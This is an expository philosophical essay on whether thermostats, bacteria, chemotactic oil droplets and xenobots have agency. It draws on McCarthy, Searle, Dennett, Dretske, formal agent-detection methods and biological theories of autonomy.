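A household thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point, the temperature chosen on the dial. Suppose the set point is 20 °C. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is at 19 °C or below and off when it reaches 21 °C. Between those temperatures, it leaves the heating as it is, whether on or off. Without this gap, the heating would rapidly switch on and off.

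In many older thermostats, the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes until it opens or closes a switch. The switch in turn affects the temperature, forming a feedback loop. People find it natural to say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. Whether this could be literally true has become a standard test for theories of belief and agency.

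### Three beliefs and one goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that a thermostat could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

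The thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* turns the heating on when the room is one degree below its setting and off when it is one degree above. McCarthy gave it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on.

He wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, and proposed standards for judging a whole set of such claims together. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and include the obvious consequences of some of the others. They should change sensibly as new observations come in, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller one is better. Stones therefore have no beliefs by these standards, because they do nothing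 that a belief would help to explain. The thermostat meets the standards fairly well, although it doesn't reason.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a simple thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people. But he thought they were somewhat useful even here. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, but "it believes the room is too cold" applies to all of them. This way of talking also helps with repairs. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

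These are good reasons for a plumber to talk about beliefs, but the thermostat may still fail McCarthy's own test of legitimacy. If Anna believes the room is too cold, she may put on a sweater, shut the window or complain, depending on what else she believes and wants. When we say the thermostat believes it, we learn only that the switch closes. McCarthy refused to consider objections of this kind because he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. But he granted that the thermostat doesn't understand the concept "too cold", and that the structure of the sentence belongs to our language, not to the thermostat. On Davidson's view that beliefs depend on one another for their content, this comes close to conceding that the state is not a belief about cold.

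### Searle's objection

Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He thought that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that a "hunk of metal on the wall" is not a candidate for having them. He argued that if it did have beliefs, so would telephones and light switches, and artificial intelligence could not explain what distinguishes minds from everything else. In his view, we describe tools in mental terms because they extend our own purposes, and these descriptions are only metaphors.

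McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery, only to systems for which doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about them. He thought this was sometimes true of thermostats. For example, you can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if no set had more than one member, but a number system should still include them.

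McCarthy is right that his standards don't imply that minds are everywhere. Searle also acknowledged that he asserted his starting point without arguing for it, and his list of kinds of belief seems too demanding, since a mouse might believe that there is food behind the stove without being dogmatic about it. However, the candle, like Couto's heat-seeking missiles, shows only that talk of beliefs is useful, not that it is true. The comparison with numbers doesn't settle the matter either. We count 0 and 1 as numbers because they obey the same laws of arithmetic as 7, but the thermostat's beliefs obey very few of the laws of belief, because they don't combine with other beliefs or lead to new ones. Calling them beliefs is more like calling a point a circle of radius zero. It does no harm as long as nobody expects the thermostat's beliefs to work like ordinary ones.

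### When a thermostat would need beliefs

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it will do. The thermostat seems to meet this condition, and he was willing to credit it with a handful of beliefs and desires. But the intentional stance adds nothing to the design stance here. Anyone who knows that the thermostat switches at 19 and 21 degrees can predict, with no more effort, everything they could predict by attributing beliefs to it.

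The thermostat's beliefs are also hardly about anything. The same thermostat could control a refrigerator without any internal change, so nothing in it makes its state a belief about a room rather than about the inside of a refrigerator.

Suppose that engineers add a camera that can detect shivering, a microphone for complaints and a connection to the weather forecast. They also let the thermostat close the blinds, order fuel and call a repair service. This thermostat would be no good in a refrigerator, where most of its states would have nothing to respond to. The more connections it has with rooms, heating and people, the fewer other things its states could be about. Its design also becomes too complicated for most people to use to predict what it will do, but we can still predict a call to the repair service by saying that it wants the people to be warm and thinks that the boiler has broken.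 In his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), McCarthy similarly planned to make the thermostat more elaborate until people found it hard to describe without mental terms.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that a mental description can capture what behaviours with different physical causes have in common. His example is an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else, but in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A plain thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so we don't need a desire to explain what its movements have in common.

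### What the bent strip explains

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an agent must think and do things, and that "the thinking must explain the doing" ("Machines, Plants and Animals", 1999). The thermostat's metal strip shows why the last condition is a separate one. How far the strip bends indicates the temperature, and the bending also closes the switch. So the thermostat has an internal state that means something, at least in the way that smoke means fire, and that state causes its behaviour. But what the state means doesn't explain why the thermostat moves the switch, only why a designer, who knew that the strip indicated temperature, connected the two.

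Learning changes this. Suppose a young bird eats a striped caterpillar, gets sick and avoids striped caterpillars from then on. A state in its brain already indicated stripes before the meal, but had no control over what the bird ate. The state gained that control because it indicated stripes and eating the striped caterpillar had made the bird sick, so what the state means is now part of the reason the bird turns away.

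We can compare Dennett's and Dretske's views using two imaginary thermostats. The first has all the extra sensors and abilities, but engineers wrote its rules in advance and nothing that happens to it changes them. Dennett would say it has beliefs. Dretske would say the meaning of its states explains what the engineers did. The second thermostat has only a strip and a switch, and at first the strip doesn't control the switch. The thermostat tries different connections and keeps the one that holds the temperature nearest to 20 degrees. After a week it behaves like an ordinary thermostat, so Dennett's intentional stance again adds nothing. But the strip came to control the switch because it indicated temperature, so by Dretske's standard its meaning helps to explain the behaviour.

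Dretske's account has the odd consequence that if a factory copied the wiring of the thermostat that had learned, the copies would do exactly what the original does, but only the original would do it because of what its state means. This difference doesn't help anyone predict what the thermostats will do, but it matters when asking whether a thermostat's reasons are its own or its designer's, and Dretske has the better account of that question. Even the thermostat that learned, though, learned only how to reach 20 degrees, a target somebody else chose.

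### Calculating whether something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned part of this dispute into a calculation. An observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs compares two families of explanation. A device responds to its inputs according to some rule, and an agent chooses the outputs that best serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each family contains many possible rules or goals, and the observer averages over them. If both families start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

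P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability that the agent family gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device family gave to it.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, whereas an agent headed for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device one. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the route needed only 36, because few simple rules would have got it there.

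Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because the rule "If it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The part of AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead is also purely reactive, but saying that it wants to win at Go is much easier than listing its parameters. Dennett treats the plain and the elaborate thermostat differently for a similar reason.

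Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world differently.

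The simplest example from Kenton and colleagues is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If it starts choosing left, its rule for choosing depends on what its choices lead to. Kenton and colleagues look for this dependence and give an algorithm that finds it from such experiments.

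The thermostat fails their test because it does not adapt if somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which fits what Dretske says about designers. They would disagree with him about a thermostat that learned its rule and can no longer change it, because it would have the history Dretske asks for but would not adapt if the heater changed later.

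### A worked example

In an invented example, an observer considers two hypotheses about a thermostat. The device hypothesis is that the thermostat closes the switch when the room is cold and opens it when the room is warm. The agent hypothesis is that the thermostat does whatever will bring the room to 20 degrees. The observer initially gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and assumes that, under either one, the thermostat makes a wrong move one time in twenty.

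The observer checks the thermostat ten times, and it always does what both hypotheses predict. Under either hypothesis, the probability of this is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 0.60, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is still one half, and another thousand checks of the same kind wouldn't change it.

An electrician then wires the heat pump backwards, so that closing the switch cools the room. The observer waits a few days, long enough for an agent to discover the change, and finds the room at 15 degrees with the switch closed. This had a probability of 0.95 under the device hypothesis but 0.05 under the agent hypothesis, because closing the switch is now a mistake. The observer warms the room with a portable heater, lets it cool, and sees the thermostat close the switch again.

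| Observations so far | Device hypothesis | Agent hypothesis | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten before the rewiring | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.50 |
| One more after it | 0.569 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Two more after it | 0.540 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

Someone could still defend the agent hypothesis by saying that the thermostat believes closing the switch warms the room, and that no experience could change this belief. The two hypotheses would then make the same predictions, and the probability would stay at one half. But such a belief adds nothing to the rule "close the switch when it is cold", and McCarthy didn't ascribe any belief about the furnace to his thermostat.

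Another defence is that the thermostat changed its goal and now wants to get the room away from 20 degrees. Orseau and colleagues allow for changes of goal, and their method still classified a triangle as an agent when it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. But they give a change at step *t* a probability of only 1/(*t* + 1), which is one in eleven after ten observations. If the electrician corrected the wiring, the thermostat would have to change its goal back at that moment, and change it again every time anyone switched the wires. An observer can therefore learn more from a few such experiments than from years of watching.

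### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Kenton and colleagues judged the thermostat alone differently from the thermostat with its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that every judgement about agency depends on choices like whether to include the designers. In their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether something meets any of these conditions depends on a "reference frame", their term for a set of decisions about how to apply the conditions.

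We could say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, just as we could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, so we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from these. The condition about adapting has a similar problem, because a working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule does.

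Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but passengers about to step onto the platform have a good reason to measure it against the platform. Similarly, someone who wants to know what this thermostat will do after the rewiring should leave the designers out, because they won't be there. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain.

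Some disagreements are about which kind of agency matters. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) note in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a standard AI textbook lists "simple reflex agents", of which the thermostat is a stock example. But they require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. A thermostat does none of this, and someone who calls it a simple reflex agent could agree.

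Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to Abel and colleagues that agency then becomes a property of a perspective rather than of the system. They propose to look inside the system instead, and distinguish three classes. A Class I system has no memory, and apart from some noise we could work out its input from its output. A Class II system has internal states that depend on the past, but it follows a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system does. If *T* is the rule and *R* the response, then

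*T*(next) = *G*(*T*(now), *R*(now))

where *G* determines how the rule changes. They claim that only Class III systems can have agency, but not that all of them do.

Kagan and colleagues put the thermostat in Class I, which seems wrong by their own standards. If the heating is on, we can't tell whether the room is at 12 degrees or 18. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 19 or at 21. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and they treat it as a sign of memory. They also list "Bang Bang" thermostats, which switch fully on or off, under Class II. The thermostat in their simulation is really a timer, because it follows a fixed switching schedule whatever its input is.

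The mistake doesn't affect their main conclusion, because an ordinary thermostat never changes its rule and so isn't in Class III either. A thermostat that learned how slowly the house warms up, and started the furnace earlier as a result, could be in Class III. So could one whose metal strip weakened slightly every time it closed the switch, since its own activity would gradually change the temperature at which it switched. But this wear wouldn't bring it any closer to being an agent. It matters whether the rule changes because of how well it has worked, and the three classes don't distinguish this from other changes.

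### The five questions

*Would it behave differently if its acts had different effects?* It would, but only in a limited way. If the heater is more powerful, the room reaches 21 degrees sooner and the thermostat switches off sooner. This is more than the navigation system of the *Royal Majesty* could do. But if closing the switch makes the room colder, the thermostat keeps it closed until somebody repairs the wiring.

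*Is anything good or bad for it?* Nothing seems to be. A cold room is bad for the people in it, and a broken thermostat is bad for its owner. If a thermostat really wanted its room to be at 20 degrees, and if satisfying a being's desires is good for it, then we could do a lot of good by putting thousands of thermostats in a warehouse kept at 20 degrees. Hardly anyone would believe this, which is a reason to doubt that McCarthy's "goal" is a desire.

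The thermostat's goals come from its designer, who built it to control temperature, and from whoever turned the dial to 20.

A thermostat can't find a new way to control the temperature when its usual one fails. When the valve stuck in McCarthy's house, the family turned off the whole heating system, let the house cool and then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy noted that the system was physically capable of doing this itself, but it kept sending the signal that no longer worked.

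A thermostat cannot revise its goals. Some thermostats lower the set point at night, but only because somebody programmed a schedule. Nothing in the thermostat could count as a reason for preferring 18 degrees to 20.

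## The bacterium and the oil droplet: whether agency needs life

A bacterium swimming towards sugar needs the sugar because it will die without food, whereas a thermostat would last just as long in a room that was always too cold. Several philosophers and biologists think this need is what makes the bacterium an agent. A drop of oil can also travel towards a chemical source, and can even take the shortest route through a maze to reach it. If the bacterium acts and the droplet doesn't, the reason can't just be that the bacterium reaches what it moves towards.

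### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims with several thin filaments called flagella, each turned by a tiny motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. The bacterium can change how long each run lasts, but it can't steer towards anything.

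Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured the runs and tumbles of swimming bacteria in 1972 with a microscope that followed single cells in three dimensions. In a uniform liquid, the average run lasted 0.86 seconds and the average tumble 0.14 seconds. The cells swam at about 14 micrometres per second. Their runs got longer when they swam towards a higher concentration of an attractant, such as an amino acid, but stayed about as long as usual when they swam away from it.

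Even a small difference in run length is enough to bring the cell closer to food. Suppose it can only move towards the food or away from it, and that its runs last 1.1 seconds towards the food and 0.9 seconds away from it. After one run each way, it is 2.8 micrometres closer. Including two tumbles, this takes about 2.3 seconds, so the cell gets a millimetre closer in about 14 minutes, although it spends nearly half its swimming time going the wrong way.

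To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect whether conditions are improving. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that *Salmonella*, a related bacterium, does this by comparing concentrations at different times rather than in different places. They quickly mixed the bacteria with extra attractant, so the concentration rose suddenly but was the same everywhere. For a while the bacteria hardly tumbled, as if they were swimming towards a source. When the concentration suddenly fell, they tumbled much more than usual.

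In 1986, Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured how far back the comparison goes. They stuck *E. coli* cells to glass by a flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell's body instead of the flagellum, and gave them short pulses of attractant. For about a second after a pulse, the motor was more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise, and for about three seconds after that it was less likely than usual. This response means the cell in effect compares the attractant level over the last second with the level over the three seconds before it.

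This memory is chemical. When an attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface, the receptors stop activating a messenger protein that makes the motors turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles less. Enzymes then attach small chemical tags to the receptors, which makes them active again even though the attractant is still there. Tagging takes several seconds, so the number of tags reflects the concentration a few moments ago, and the amount of active messenger reflects how the concentration has changed since then. If the concentration stops rising, tagging returns the receptors to their usual activity, and the cell goes back to its usual rate of tumbling.

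### How a droplet finds its way through a maze

In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) filled a small maze with an alkaline liquid and put a lump of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. At the entrance they placed a droplet of oil or organic solvent containing a fatty acid. The droplet travelled through the maze to the gel by the shortest path. According to *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), a post on a chemistry blog, the channels were a millimetre wide and the droplet moved at about a millimetre per second. A run took about a minute. Neatorama's *Humans and rats can traverse a maze and so can a drop* (2010) describes one droplet that went off course twice and then got back on course.

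The droplet moves because of differences in surface tension, the force that makes the surface of a liquid behave like a stretched skin.

1. In the alkaline liquid, molecules of fatty acid lose a hydrogen ion. They then act like soap and lower the surface tension.
2. Acid spreads from the gel into the maze and gives the molecules their hydrogen ions back. There is therefore less of the soap-like form towards the exit, and the surface tension is higher there.
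3. The surface of the liquid flows from low tension to high tension, while liquid deeper down flows the other way. The surface flow carries the droplet towards the exit.

Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014), in *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, showed that a maze can be solved this way without a droplet. They put the fatty acid in the liquid and sprinkled grains of red dye at the entrance. The dye marked the shortest path in about ten seconds, and in one maze it had marked every possible path after about a minute. They also built a maze from the street map of central Budapest, and there the shortest path took up to a minute to appear.

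A simple model explains why the shortest path wins. Let *c* be the concentration of the soap-like form, and set it to 1 at the entrance and 0 at the exit. Once it has settled down, it satisfies Laplace's equation,

∇²*c* = 0

which means that it falls evenly along any corridor without branches. If one corridor from entrance to exit is 40 millimetres long and another is 60, *c* falls by 1/40 per millimetre in the short one and by 1/60 in the long one. The slope in the short corridor is one and a half times as steep, so the surface flows faster there. In a dead end, *c* is the same all the way along, so there is no slope to follow. The differences between the routes are therefore already present in the liquid, and the droplet doesn't have to compare anything.

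Reynolds (2010, *Maze-solving by chemotaxis*) found in simulations that a body following a chemical gradient takes the shortest route through a maze, whatever the layout. He points out that parasitic worms also take the shortest route through the air-filled pores in soil to the plants they prefer. Perhaps the worms are agents, but taking the shortest route isn't a reason to think so if grains of dye do equally well.

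The chemist Martin Hanczyc, in *Droplets* (2014), compares the maze-solver to "a ball rolling down a hill", because somebody else has to set up the gradient and the droplet stops when it reaches the lowest point. He and his colleagues made droplets that depend less on the experimenter. These are made of nitrobenzene and carry their own fuel, oleic anhydride. The fuel reacts with the water to produce surfactant, a soap-like substance, which makes the droplet move for minutes or hours. The droplet moves away from its own waste products, which would otherwise slow the reaction.

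### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), propose three conditions that are meant to separate agents from everything else.

An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A pen, a lamp and a desk make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A bacterium consists of processes that would each run down without the others. Its enzymes help make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this continuous self-production autopoiesis. The maze droplet stays in one piece because oil and water don't mix, and it makes none of its own oil.

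*Interactional asymmetry.* An agent must be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require it to supply all the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. They require it to change the conditions of the interaction. Slightly simplified, they write

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

where *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *p* is some condition that affects how the two influence each other. The equations for *S* and *E* treat both sides alike. But the system can sometimes change *p*, as the equation for Δ*p* describes, and the environment typically can't. Somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but only the diver's muscles brought this about. A bacterium changes *p* when it reverses its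 motors. The maze droplet has nothing comparable, because it responds to the acid in the same way throughout.

*Normativity* requires that what an agent does can succeed or fail by the agent's own standard. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't directed at anything, so they aren't actions. A bacterium needs food to continue existing, so moving towards food is a success for it. The droplet doesn't fail at anything if it never leaves the entrance.

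The bacterium therefore meets all three conditions and the maze droplet meets none. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency, at least when a living thing has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings. They don't think life is necessary, because the processes that keep one another going could be habits or patterns of activity in a nervous system. Other writers have since applied the definition to language models.

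Applying these conditions takes some judgement. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whoever builds the model often decides whether something counts as a changed condition or just another variable. For example, including the direction of the motors in *S* would remove the asymmetry from the equations.

The bacterium's norm is also a problem. The bacterium that meets the conditions in *Defining Agency* is one whose swimming depends on its metabolism. But Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest galactose, a sugar, still swim towards it. Most of the cell's swimming depends on what binds to its receptors, whether or not this does the cell any good. One receptor does respond to changes in the cell's own energy supply, so its swimming depends partly on its metabolism. The other receptors are useful because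 ancestors that had them were better fed. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about reflexes that benefit an organism but work independently of the rest of it, and the swimming of *E. coli* looks a lot like such a reflex.

*Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* describes how Hanczyc's fuelled droplets tend to move to wherever their reaction runs fastest, and cites the suggestion that moving towards resources and away from waste helps to keep them far from equilibrium. This sounds like a norm, but a droplet that reaches a place where the reaction runs faster also uses up its fuel sooner. When the fuel is gone, the droplet stops moving, but it is still a droplet and hasn't died. It seems closer to an agent than the maze-solver is, because it helps to produce the gradient it follows, but it doesn't produce itself.

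Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes agents as systems in which goals replace equilibria. This fits the difference between the maze droplet, which stops when nothing pulls it further, and a bacterium, which would be dead if it reached equilibrium with its surroundings.

### Agency without thought

The philosopher Tyler Burge also thinks that very simple creatures can be agents. In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), he argues that a creature can act without representing anything, let alone having beliefs and desires. His examples include an amoeba eating and a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, swimming by beating its hair-like cilia in a coordinated way. Burge counts these as actions because the whole organism does them and they serve a function for it. Digestion also serves a function, but it happens inside the organism and isn't something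 the whole organism does.

Burge calls the standards that apply to such behaviour natural norms. They apply whether or not anybody has set them or knows about them. If a paramecium swims into a patch of poison, it has done badly, even though it does not know what poison is. Davidson, by contrast, requires an agent to have a whole network of beliefs.

The two views are compatible if Burge is describing action and Davidson is describing intentional action. This distinction seems right, because we distinguish what a spider does from what merely happens to it, such as being blown off a wall, without thinking that the spider has reasons. Lacking beliefs therefore doesn't rule a machine out as an agent.

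### Organisms and algorithms

Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines have a will, partly because organisms are complex systems that nobody can model. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, argues from what organisms do for themselves. His paper *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) describes three differences between organisms and algorithms.

1. *Organisms produce themselves.* A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, and these keep up the conditions in which it can make more. Its primary goal is to continue existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goals come from a programmer, a user or somebody else outside it.
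2. *Organisms are embodied.* Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are themselves products of the genes, and they also have to fold into the right shape in conditions that the whole cell maintains. A program in a robot still needs people to provide its sensors and motors.
3. *Organisms live in a large world.* Information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems don't come with a definition. An organism has to find out what is relevant to it. An algorithm's world contains only its code, its data and the computer it runs on, and everything in that world is already well defined.

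He concludes that algorithms are tools and not proper agents, however large they get. In his view, an algorithm either acts on behalf of a real agent or doesn't act at all. He grants that simulations can imitate self-production to some extent, but doubts they could ever capture everything an organism can do. If anyone creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

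The bacterium is an awkward example of living in a large world. Jaeger says it can deal with the problem of relevance because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. But *E. coli* detects these with only five kinds of receptor, which cannot tell food from a useless chemical of similar shape. If a fixed set of detectors can solve the problem, it is hard to see why a machine's couldn't. Jaeger could reply that the cell built its own detectors, while engineers built the machine's. But his argument would then depend on self-production rather than on the size of the world.

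### Whether self-production explains goals

Jaeger's main reason for ascribing goals to organisms is that they have to work to stay in existence. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air. It goes out if this fails, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Jaeger mentions candle flames and says that organisms go further because they build the structures that channel their energy. This explains why a cell can repair itself and lasts longer than a flame. It is less clear why building these structures should also give the cell a goal, if keeping itself going doesn't give the flame one.

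The idea that autopoiesis has a purpose is fairly recent. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces it to a 2002 paper in which Andreas Weber and Varela drew on the philosophy of Hans Jonas. Barrett thinks the resulting theories are problematically ambiguous about value and norms. A sentence like "The cell must take in sugar" has an ambiguity of this sort, since it can mean that the cell will fall apart otherwise or that it ought to take in sugar. The first sense also applies to a sandcastle, which must stay dry or it will fall apart.

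Organisms also pursue goals that don't keep them alive. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. Jaeger regards such cases as exceptions and explains most of them by the benefit to offspring and relatives. But this explanation appeals to natural selection. Salmon swim upstream because earlier salmon that did so left more descendants. If selection can explain this goal without reference to the salmon's need to maintain itself, it may also explain the bacterium's swimming, and Adler's results suggest that it does.

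Jaeger could answer that selection needs something to select, and that there first had to be things that maintained and copied themselves. That is very plausible as history, but it explains where the goals of living things came from. Something else might have goals with a different history, just as a machine-made coin is still a coin even though all coins were once struck by hand.

Self-production is better at explaining why things can be good or bad for a bacterium. Poison damages the processes that make the bacterium what it is, whereas a program, Jaeger notes, can be stored, or erased and reloaded, without any effect on how it performs. The contrast isn't perfect, because laboratories keep *E. coli* frozen for years and thaw it when they need it, and a frozen cell isn't producing anything. But at ordinary temperatures a cell that stops working falls apart, while a computer stays as it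 is when switched off.

Searle's view that mental states are as biological as digestion is about minds, whereas Jaeger thinks a bacterium is an agent without any cognition. Searle thought that brains cause minds through their physical powers and that running a program doesn't reproduce those powers, just as a computer simulation of digestion won't digest a pizza. People who use his view to argue that machines can't be agents seem to assume that agency requires mental states. If it does, a bacterium isn't an agent either, even though it is alive.

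Even if mental states are biological phenomena, nonliving things might also be able to have them. Filtering blood is a biological phenomenon, and a dialysis machine does it. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle accepted that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a program could be enough to give it those powers.

In reply to the biological view, Strasser and Wilby suggest that the way living beings fulfil the conditions for agency may be only one of several, an idea philosophers call multiple realisation. They offer this as a starting assumption, and we can't conclude from it alone that any machine is an agent. We would also have to know what the conditions are and check whether the machine fulfils them. We can tell that a dialysis machine filters blood, for example, because we know what filtering is and can test the blood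 afterwards.

The definition by Barandiaran and colleagues at least provides conditions of this sort, and it doesn't mention cells. But they think a system that only satisfies a norm from outside, for example by optimising a fixed function, isn't a model of agency. This would exclude many machines because of where their norms come from, not because they aren't alive.

### Xenobots

Most things are either built or alive, which makes it hard to tell which of the two matters for agency. Xenobots are both, because they are small bodies designed on a computer and built out of frog cells. Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard described how they made them in "A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms" (2020).

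A program started with random arrangements of two kinds of simulated block, which stood for skin cells and for heart muscle cells that contract by themselves. It kept the arrangements that moved furthest, varied them, and repeated this over many generations. Blackiston then built some of the winning designs by hand from the cells of *Xenopus laevis* embryos, using forceps and a cauterising tool. The results were less than a millimetre wide, walked across the bottom of a dish and lived for about a week on the yolk stored in their cells. They also closed their wounds when the researchers cut them, which nobody had designed them to do.

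In 2021, Blackiston, Levin and colleagues made xenobots without sculpting them. They took tissue from the outer layer of frog embryos and left it alone, and it formed a ball, grew cilia and began to swim. In a frog, such cilia move mucus over the skin. Groups of these xenobots also swept loose particles into piles.

Later that year, in "Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms", Kriegman and his co-authors put xenobots in a dish with thousands of loose frog cells. The swimming xenobots pushed the cells into piles. Piles that were large enough grew into new swimming xenobots, and some of these made further piles. With round xenobots, the process soon stopped. A program searched for a better shape and found a C shape, which kept the process going for more generations. The researchers had to supply new loose cells for each generation.

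Gizem Gumuskaya, Levin and colleagues (2023) grew similar "anthrobots" from adult human windpipe cells, so frog cells aren't essential either. When they placed clusters of anthrobots on a scratch in a layer of human nerve cells, the nerve cells grew across the gap underneath. Nobody had designed the anthrobots to promote this growth, and windpipe cells aren't known to do so in the body.

Levin concludes that the distinction between machines and organisms has broken down. In "Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines" (2021), he and Bongard argue that the distinction depends on an old idea of what machines are like. He also thinks that agency comes in degrees, and that we should find out by experiment how much a thing has. One of his measures is how distant a thing's goals can be in space and time. A bacterium with a memory of four seconds can't have very distant goals.

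His critics emphasise how ordinary the cells' behaviour is. Embryologists have known for decades that tissue from this part of a frog embryo will round up and grow cilia. Sticky cells clump when pushed together, and young frog tissue often heals. On this view, the novelty is mostly in the cells' surroundings. Others reject the claim about machines. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson, whose work Jaeger draws on, holds that an organism's goals come from its own organisation and a machine's don't, so using living cells as parts doesn't turn organisms into machines.

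The critics seem to be right about the piles. As far as anyone has shown, the xenobots swim in the same way whether the piles grow into new xenobots or stay heaps of dead particles. The walking xenobots are an even clearer case, because they don't feed and walking one way is no better for them than another. By the standards of Barandiaran and colleagues, this walking resembles a Parkinson's tremor, because it comes from the body but serves no norm. So a living thing can do something striking that isn't an action, and being alive can't be what makes a movement an action.

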